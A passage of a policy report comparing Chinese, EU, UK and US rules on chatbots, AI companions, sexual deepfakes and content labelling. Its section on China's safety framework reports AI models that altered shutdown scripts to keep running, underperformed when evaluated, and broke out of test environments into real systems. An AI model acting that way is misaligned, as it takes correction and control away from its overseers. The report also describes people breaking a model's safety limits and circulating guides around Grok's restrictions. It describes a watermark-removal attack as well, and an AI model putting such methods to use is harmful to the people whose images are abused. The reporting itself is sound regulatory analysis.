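The penalties for breaking the Measures mostly come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Criminal law also applies and can bring severe consequences, as two prosecutions for obscenity show.

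The developers of AlienChat, a companion app, went to prison. They never filed the app with regulators, and they connected it to an overseas language model without a security assessment before launching it in June 2023. When police detained them in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 chats, or 29%, as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. The sample can't show how common such chats were among users who didn't pay.

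The trial centred on the system prompt that the developers had written for the model. The journalist Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court quoted phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed" as evidence of intent. The developers' review process checked only the descriptions of the app's characters, not the conversations. Prosecutors had charged the developers with disseminating obscene material, but in September 2025 the court convicted them of *producing* it, relying on the Interim Measures' rule that a provider is responsible as a producer. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months.

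In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang said his client had edited the prompt to make the chatbot more intelligent and emotionally responsive, and that foreign models of the time were prone to sexual replies anyway. He argued that the chats were private and that users had steered them. He also said a warning or an order to fix the app would have been a fairer response to a start-up that had not built the underlying model.

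Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned whether the developers were producers. In his view, they had supplied a tool and at most helped users make pornography, and it was odd to convict the developers when nobody had charged the users.

On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court rejected the main aim of the appeal. The court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged, according to the newspaper 扬子晚报 (*国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变*, 2026). The addition of dissemination is surprising because the lower court had accepted that one-to-one chats do not spread in the usual way.

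The defence has a reasonable point about causation, because the developers contributed less to the replies if the foreign model would have produced the same ones without the prompt. But it is hard to call the replies accidental when the prompt included an instruction to expect explicit sexual content. The defence's argument that prison was excessive is stronger, because the conversations were private and the regulator had gentler measures available.

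A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, took a similar view of responsibility in a second case. As 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes, a former programmer at a large games company and five others broke a model's safety limits and sold access to a chatbot that also made pictures. The chatbot ran on an overseas platform from January 2025 and generated more than 370,000 still images. Experts checked 12,500 of them and classified over 9,000 as obscene. The group earned $24,000. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of the six appealed.

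The Yuyao defendants also blamed the users, who had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output. Judge Zhu Zhanglin added that courts should not treat the number of images as they would in an ordinary case, because AI can produce thousands with little effort. The judge also said courts should distinguish public distribution from closed conversations, which would have helped AlienChat's developers.

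Neither case shows that the filing system works, because neither group used it. AlienChat ran for ten months, eight of them after the Measures took effect, before the police stepped in. The CAC's enforcement campaign of April 2026 may catch more unfiled services.

The AlienChat case has affected companies that do comply. The South China Morning Post cites reports that some developers have expanded their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters. Developers fear prison much more than a failed test, so they may well block more than the standards require.

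### The case for the system, and the case against

The Measures' stated aim is to give equal weight to development and security. The newer standard's introduction adds that generative AI has created many new risks, which make a safety baseline urgent. Chinese publishers and social networks already have to keep out the same kinds of content. From the government's point of view, a chatbot that gave anyone the forbidden material on request would undermine those rules.

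Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that the government's top priority is to keep control of information, because services offered to the public need a security review for content, while providers have lighter duties before launch for other risks. The standards support this inference, since they require a company to have at least 50 test questions about harm to the national image but only 20 about invasion of privacy.

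Some of the protections, such as those against defamation and the spread of ethnic hatred, would be popular almost anywhere. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes experts who say that companies must not cross safety limits to gain more users, and many Western regulators would agree.

The objection is that the same system also protects the government from its citizens' questions. An accurate account of a local official's corruption or of the 1959–61 famine could "harm the national image". A developer who isn't sure what is allowed will tend to make the model refuse or repeat the official position. The limit on excessive refusals doesn't solve this, because it applies only to questions the company has decided are permissible.

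Critics also say the process leaves companies uncertain. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedures were poorly formalised and changed constantly, so companies could learn little from one another's experience. Some companies may prefer to sell to businesses, or to launch abroad while they wait. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filings and reduce compliance costs.

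The economic objection has weakened since then. Companies had filed 1,245 services by October 2026, so the procedure hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots, although it may have delayed or deterred some of the smaller ones. These numbers don't affect the political objection, because a faster procedure would still require the same refusals.

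## China: rules and guidance on risks other than content

The tests that a Chinese chatbot must pass before launch are about what it says. No Chinese rule published by early December 2026 seems to require developers to test whether their models can break into a computer network or help someone build a weapon. The government has described such dangers in growing detail since 2024, but mostly in non-binding guidance. Its most detailed binding rules on harms beyond content concern companion chatbots.

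### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, adding Article 20, the law's first article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

Article 20 sets tasks for the state and gives developers no duties they could breach. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the tasks include supporting basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and infrastructure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, add that the state must improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision.

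Other parts of the amendment do affect companies by raising fines for breaches of general cybersecurity duties and extending the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). An AI company with a badly secured network therefore risks a larger fine, as do companies in other industries, such as banks.

The CAC had been regulating chatbots under older laws for more than two years before Article 20, so Yin and colleagues overstate the article's role when they call it the "statutory bedrock" of Chinese AI governance. CSET says the new language is about state support for AI. Regulators could still cite the article as authority if they ever wanted to require tests of dangerous capabilities.

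### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the standards committee behind the content tests, has also produced three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The framework covered the risk of losing control of AI from the start. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), version 1.0 did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. A commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

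*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in Framework 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A summary of the paper on Longterm Wiki also lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control and weapons are also among the four risks that signatories of the EU's code must assess, but Framework 2.0 did not oblige anyone to assess them.

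Some of these dangers had already appeared by the time TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 cites reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but this last case closely resembles the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

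Framework 3.0 treats cyberattack as a separate risk. Attackers can now direct a complicated attack in ordinary language, while many existing defences look for fixed patterns that an AI can learn to avoid. An agent given a harmless task might also attack another system without being told to. TC260 adds in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and that people should watch whether it develops faster than they can control it.

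TC260 warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models. It also criticises closed models, because the company designs the safeguards alone and outsiders can't easily check them.

### How the framework would grade risks

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that Framework 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks. Version 3.0 names three of the factors: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. Safeguards should match the grade.

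For example, an app that suggests recipes might get a low grade even with millions of users, while an agent that helps run a regional power grid might get a high one with only a dozen, because a mistake could black out a city.

Of the three factors, the level of intelligence is the closest to a test of capability. Training compute is not one of them. A developer that publishes a model for download could not work out a grade in advance, because it does not know where people will use the model.

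The framework has no legal force, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

### Why the framework has not produced compulsory tests

Wen's expectation is plausible because TC260's guidance on content already serves as a benchmark for filings. But the framework's warnings about weapons, hacking and loss of control don't seem to have gained a similar role. The 2025 text of the content standard even dropped the clause on long-term dangers.

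In January 2026 TC260 published a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI (*网络安全标准实践指南*, 2026), but its practice guides are advisory. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July the authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models. The concerns it mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

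Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Testing guardrails would help to prevent misuse, but it would not show what a model can do once someone has removed them.

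### Guidelines and pacts on AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. AsiaOne reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

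These aims are sensible, and a developer that had met them might have stopped an agent before it reached someone else's network. But an instruction to improve is hard to enforce unless someone defines how much improvement is enough.

Industry pacts followed. In July the China Internet Association released a voluntary agreement on agents and personal data, signed by Baidu among others (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a broader convention from November, founded by 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Its eight measures include stronger security and user protection, but also faster deployment of agents in industry.

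The lead organisation was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The ministry announced that month that it would tighten control over agent devices' access to networks, according to 中新网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Tighter control could have more effect than the pacts if the ministry can keep a device off the network.

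### Binding rules on AI companions

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

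Providers must not design a service to replace real social relationships or make users addicted. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder that the replies come from an AI. Providers must also show users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and give them an easy way to leave. The chatbot may not keep talking to stop them from leaving.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* summarise the draft. The agencies changed several parts of it.

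| | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction; excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives at all; other human-like services need consent for under-14s |
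| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings |
| Risk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| User numbers that trigger an assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 active each month | Same |

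The final version is stricter about children but gives companies more freedom elsewhere. For example, a 15-year-old can't have a virtual boyfriend even with parental consent, but an 80-year-old may now be able to talk to a chatbot that imitates her late husband.

A company must assess the safety of its service before launch, whatever its size, and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must repeat the assessment when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if new technology changes the service significantly. The assessment covers training data, users' ages and time on the service, and how the company recognises and responds to a user in crisis. Officials review the reports once a year and can order an assessment if a company has not done one. App stores must check that a service has been assessed before they list it.

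AlienChat, the companion app whose developers went to prison, was far below the threshold of 1 million registered users, but these rules would still have required an assessment before its launch.

Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious cases or for refusing to fix a problem range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,500 to $15,000). They reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers users' lives or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also suspend the service.

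ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main chatbots, closed their personalised-agent features on the day the rules took effect. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao called this a "product adjustment". An analyst they interviewed thought the companies wanted to avoid misuse, comply with the rules and spend less on features that made little money. The timing strongly suggests that the rules played some part.

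These rules go beyond content because a chatbot can make users dependent on it without saying anything illegal. They also ban emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The EU code covers a similar risk, harmful manipulation, but the Chinese rules address it at the scale of individual users.

The rules reduce users' privacy, because a provider can hardly notice that someone is suicidal or dependent without monitoring very personal conversations. They require encryption and restrict sharing with third parties, but the provider still has to know what its users are saying.

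Separate ethics rules from March 2026 may reach further into research. Latham & Watkins report that organisations whose AI work could pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. An ethics committee could ask whether a model helps people make weapons, but a rule requiring a test for this would be much more reliable.

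### What Chinese developers have promised

China's AI industry alliance published safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, CAICT, Tsinghua University and other institutions released a successor, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, which added promises to prevent risks from frontier AI and to cooperate internationally (汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). CAICT planned to work with signatories on disclosure and on tests to verify their actions. This work could give the commitments more weight than a company's own announcement if CAICT publishes its findings.

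Outsiders can't learn much yet from what Chinese companies publish about dangerous capabilities. METR's December 2025 list of twelve developers with published safety frameworks included none from mainland China, although Zhipu AI had promised to publish one at the Seoul summit. A company may run tests without publishing a framework, so the list doesn't measure how much testing Chinese laboratories do.

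Some of the public evidence comes from abroad. AsiaOne reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Chinese developers can reply that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.AI), to investigate the OpenAI agent's break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

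### The single AI law

China once planned a comprehensive AI law like the EU's. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a shift towards promoting AI within existing laws, although officials continued to study a unified law. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presents the amendment as part of a move to regulate AI by sector.

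Regulating one kind of service at a time lets China make rules quickly. The CAC took less than four months to turn its draft rule on AI companions into a final one, while the EU took more than three years to get from a proposal to the AI Act. The drawback is that these rules can fail to cover risks that come from the model itself rather than from a particular kind of service.

Interest in a broader law revived in 2026. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into wider AI legislation. In early November, the state's economic planner described plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says the plans are likely to affect companies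 such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but mentions no published text or timetable.

### Is China moving towards frontier safety rules?

There is a good case that China is moving toward closer regulation of AI risks other than content. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees the measures on ethics, agents and companions as a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. Political support has also grown. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and Framework 3.0 used almost the same words two months later. Chinese officials already test models before launch, so they could add tests of hacking or weapons knowledge without building a new system.

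The government's priorities weigh against strict testing before release. TC260 calls innovation the first priority of AI governance in the same document that warns of catastrophe. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of agents and smart devices, according to Chambers, and supports open-source development. Strict tests could slow both adoption and open-source development. Officials also see some of the danger as coming from abroad. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. China could address that concern by improving its defences against American models, without any new tests of Chinese ones.

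For now, the second reading describes the law better. The warnings have become more specific over three versions of the framework, but a developer can ignore the sections on weapons or loss of control without breaking any rule. The standards announced in November could change this if they set pass marks for dangerous capabilities and officials reject filings for models that fail.

Even then, tests tied to the filing system would apparently miss models that a company only uses internally or publishes for download. To cover those models, China would need rules that apply to developers before they offer any service.

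## Sexual deepfakes and labels on AI-generated content

All four governments have acted against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings that sexualise a real person. The largest case so far involves Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. The EU, China and California also require companies to mark many kinds of AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it.

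### What Grok produced

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) dates the scandal to January 2026, when users discovered that Grok would turn ordinary photos posted online into sexualised images of women, politicians and reportedly minors. A user could reply to someone's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The *New York Times* counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images of an 11-day period. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum:

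23,000 / 4,600,000 = 0.5%

0.5% × 20,000 = 100 images in the sample

The sample included only about 100 such images, so sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It is also often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is under 18. The group counted adults in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million images were not nudes.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X first responded publicly by saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The developers in China's two obscenity cases also blamed their users, but the courts rejected that argument. It is weak in X's case too, because the company built the editing tool and its own chatbot posted the images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety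 team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI announced technical restrictions in January. In June, *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing.

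### The European and British investigations

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, not AI models. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

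Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a related system, though X might reply that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right at least for the version that answered users inside X.

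The investigation was still open on 3 December. The US government will probably oppose any fine. It is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn an earlier €120 million fine, which the Commission imposed on X for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation of X in January under the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. But the act was designed for services where users share or search for content, so Ofcom could investigate the images on X more easily than images that someone made in Grok's separate app and did not share.

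In October, Ofcom warned X about its handling of illegal hate and terrorist content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)). The warning did not settle whether X broke the law over Grok's images. Since February, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence applies to the user, even if the image never appears online.

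### The American response

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules.

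The act mainly regulates publication. It does not require the developer of an image generator to build safeguards, and a victim has to find the image before she can ask for its removal. Grok is an awkward case because it both made the images and posted them. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company published them "knowingly", which is difficult when software replies automatically.

State officials acted sooner than federal ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later sent a letter demanding that it stop producing and distributing the images. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to the company the following week. Attorneys general usually say little before they sue or settle, so it is hard to tell how far these inquiries have progressed. xAI also faces private lawsuits. Vergnolle cites claims that the company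 trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out "industry-standard guardrails".

### What China would require

Before launching a service like Grok, a Chinese company would have to pass the CAC's content tests. The 2023 rules on synthetic media would also require it to verify users' identities and tell them to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they want to edit. If the service produced obscene images anyway, the company would be responsible as their producer, and its managers could go to prison.

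Chinese law would therefore stop most of what Grok did, largely by banning obscenity. That ban also covers pornographic images of consenting adults and of people who don't exist. The EU's new rule depends much more on whether the person in the picture consented.

### The EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The Commission did not include this ban in its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December.

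The article's text in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A provider may not offer a system intended to produce such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. Examples of safeguards in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting victims report abuse. A provider does not break the law each time its safeguards fail to block an image, but it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

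| Who | What the ban requires |
| --- | --- |
| A website that undresses people in photos | Close to EU users, or reliably obtain the consent of the person shown |
| A general chatbot that edits photos | Build safeguards and correct misuse |
| Someone who removes an open model's safeguards and offers the result | Take responsibility as the provider of a new system |
| A business that uses an image generator | Not use it in order to make such material |
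| A private person at home | Nothing under the AI Act, though criminal law may apply |

The last row follows from the Act's definition of a "deployer", which excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an AI tool to undress a classmate in a photo therefore does not breach the ban, although the company that supplied the tool may. Köver (2026) explains the row on open models in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Civil-society groups had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies.

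The ban does not cover images in which intimate parts are hidden and nobody is doing anything sexually explicit. A chatbot can therefore comply while generating images of a colleague in a bikini without her consent, one of the most common requests from Grok's users. The Take It Down Act has a similar limit. The European Union says the narrow scope respects freedom of expression, and it also exempts cartoonish images, medical uses and virtual clothes fitting. These exemptions are sensible, but because the ban excludes images without nudity or sexually explicit activity, it would not have prevented a large share of the images in the 3 million estimate.

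### Who will enforce the ban

Köver reports that national authorities enforce the AI Act's prohibitions, with the AI Office coordinating. This is true for most small nudification websites, but Grok falls under the AI Office because it is built into a very large platform and its provider also made the underlying model. The maximum fine for breaking a prohibition is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

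Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but sites run by anonymous owners outside Europe may ignore it. The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that help people find these tools, asking Apple, Google and Meta on 2 December how they keep such apps off their platforms (Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026)). It is also consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

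Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban, given that it had not finished enforcing the DSA. For X, the existing law might have been enough. But the DSA's risk duties do not apply to small websites, and they apply to a platform only after the tool exists. The ban also puts pressure on careful companies. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people but that users can get round the blocks, so they too may have to show that their safeguards are adequate.

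### Visible labels and hidden marks

Labels would have done little for the people in Grok's images. The pictures humiliated them even though most viewers could see that a chatbot had made the images. Labels address deception, such as a fake video of a politician that viewers take for real.

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. Hidden marks are meant to be read by software, and the two main kinds are metadata and watermarks. *Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside the content. A company can sign it digitally so that software can detect tampering, but a screenshot doesn't copy it. A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes in the brightness of pixels, so it can survive a screenshot.

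Text is harder to watermark. In one method, the software uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly more likely to choose the next word from the green half. A detector that uses the same rule then counts the green words, which make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green words from 50% to 65%. In a 200-word text, the detector finds 130 green words instead of the expected 100. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach that number by chance. In a 40-word text, it finds 26 instead of 20. About 1 in 25 unmarked texts would reach that number by chance, so accusing people on that evidence would often mean accusing them falsely.

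### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put machine-readable marks in the output. Deployers who publish a deepfake must visibly disclose that AI made or altered it. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A provider's machine-readable mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

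The Act's definition of a deepfake covers fake objects, places and events as well as people, and does not require intent to deceive. An invented photo of a flooded railway station can therefore count. Spell-checking, minor cropping and computer code do not need marks.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

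Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how to comply. They accept that no single technique is good enough in most cases, so signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. Free-form text can't carry metadata and needs only a watermark, and very short text, under about 200 tokens, needs neither. Signatories must also:

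- keep the marks they find in files that users upload, where technically feasible
- forbid users to strip marks from the output
- offer a detector, normally free, that tells people whether the company's system made a piece of content

A fact-checker who does not know which system made a video would still have to try one detector after another. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, explains that signatories must therefore make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could do this, for example, by adding a readable signpost to the content to show which detector to use.

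About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Neither xAI nor X appears on the published list. Companies that don't sign have to convince regulators that their own methods work.

### China's labelling rules

China's labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The measures place duties on the service that generates the content, the person who posts it and the platform.

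The company that runs the generator must add metadata that identifies the company and states that the content is AI-generated. For content that could mislead the public, such as realistic faces, voices and scenes, it must also add a visible or audible label. The standard requires the text of a video label to be at least 5% as high as the shorter side of the picture and to stay on screen for at least two seconds at the start. An audio label can be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

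A company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.

Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload and add one of three notices:

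| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata saying that the content is AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user says it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects signs of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In February 2026 the CAC announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This is evidence that officials enforce the rules, but it does not measure what share of AI content carries a label.

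### One video under four sets of rules

Suppose a man uses a large company's video generator to make a realistic clip of his city's mayor saying the tap water is poisoned. He then posts it on a major social network from his personal account.

| | The generator | The man | The platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Must add hidden marks | No duty to label if he acts privately | No duty under Article 50, but must reduce serious risks under the DSA if it is very large |
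| China | Must add metadata and a visible label | Must declare that AI made the clip | Must check the metadata and show a notice |
| UK | No general duty to mark it | No general duty to label it | Must remove it if it is illegal |
| California | Must add hidden marks and offer a visible label | No general duty to label it | From 2027, must show users the information in the marks |

In the EU, viewers may therefore see no label, even though everyone has followed Article 50. A political party that posted the same clip would have had to label it. The DSA mentions prominent marks on deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but it gives them some choice of methods.

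The UK relies on laws against particular harms. For example, someone who sends a false message may commit an offence if they know it is false and mean it to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm. No US federal law requires AI generators to mark the clips they produce. California's AI Transparency Act has required this since August 2026 for systems with more than a million monthly users, though it does not cover text.

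China has the most complete set of duties. These duties also make it easier for the state to identify who makes and spreads content, because the metadata identifies the company and platforms know their users' real names. This could help the state trace people who mock officials as well as fraudsters.

### Do the marks survive, and do platforms show them?

If the man plays the clip on one screen and films it with a phone, the copy won't have the original metadata. Watermarks can survive ordinary edits such as cropping and compression, but someone determined to deceive can often remove them. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2023) describes an attack that adds noise to a watermarked image and then reconstructs it with an AI model. Against one particularly resilient watermark, this attack removed 93–99% of the marks while keeping the images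 similar. Simpler attacks removed at most 3%.

Such a person can also avoid marks altogether by running an open model with the watermarking switched off, so a video without a mark may still be fake.

Even when the marks survive, platforms often don't use them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with intact metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was not real, in a description they had to open. *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated or AI-edited items on several large platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled only about 30%. Both tests came before the European and Californian duties began, so they provide a baseline for the new rules. The EU may see less improvement than it hopes for, because Article 50 does not make platforms display the marks it requires generators to add.

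### What the First Amendment allows

American legislators could not simply copy the Chinese rules, because the First Amendment protects most speech, including many false statements. Courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Obscenity, fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material are exceptions. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the exception for child sexual abuse material does not cover computer-generated images made without any real child, although obscenity law can still apply to them.

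Political deepfakes receive strong legal protection in the US. In 2024 California banned certain deceptive election videos. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied Kamala Harris's campaign advertising, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law and later struck it down. The law allowed labeled parodies, but the required type was so large that the label would have filled Kohls's screen.

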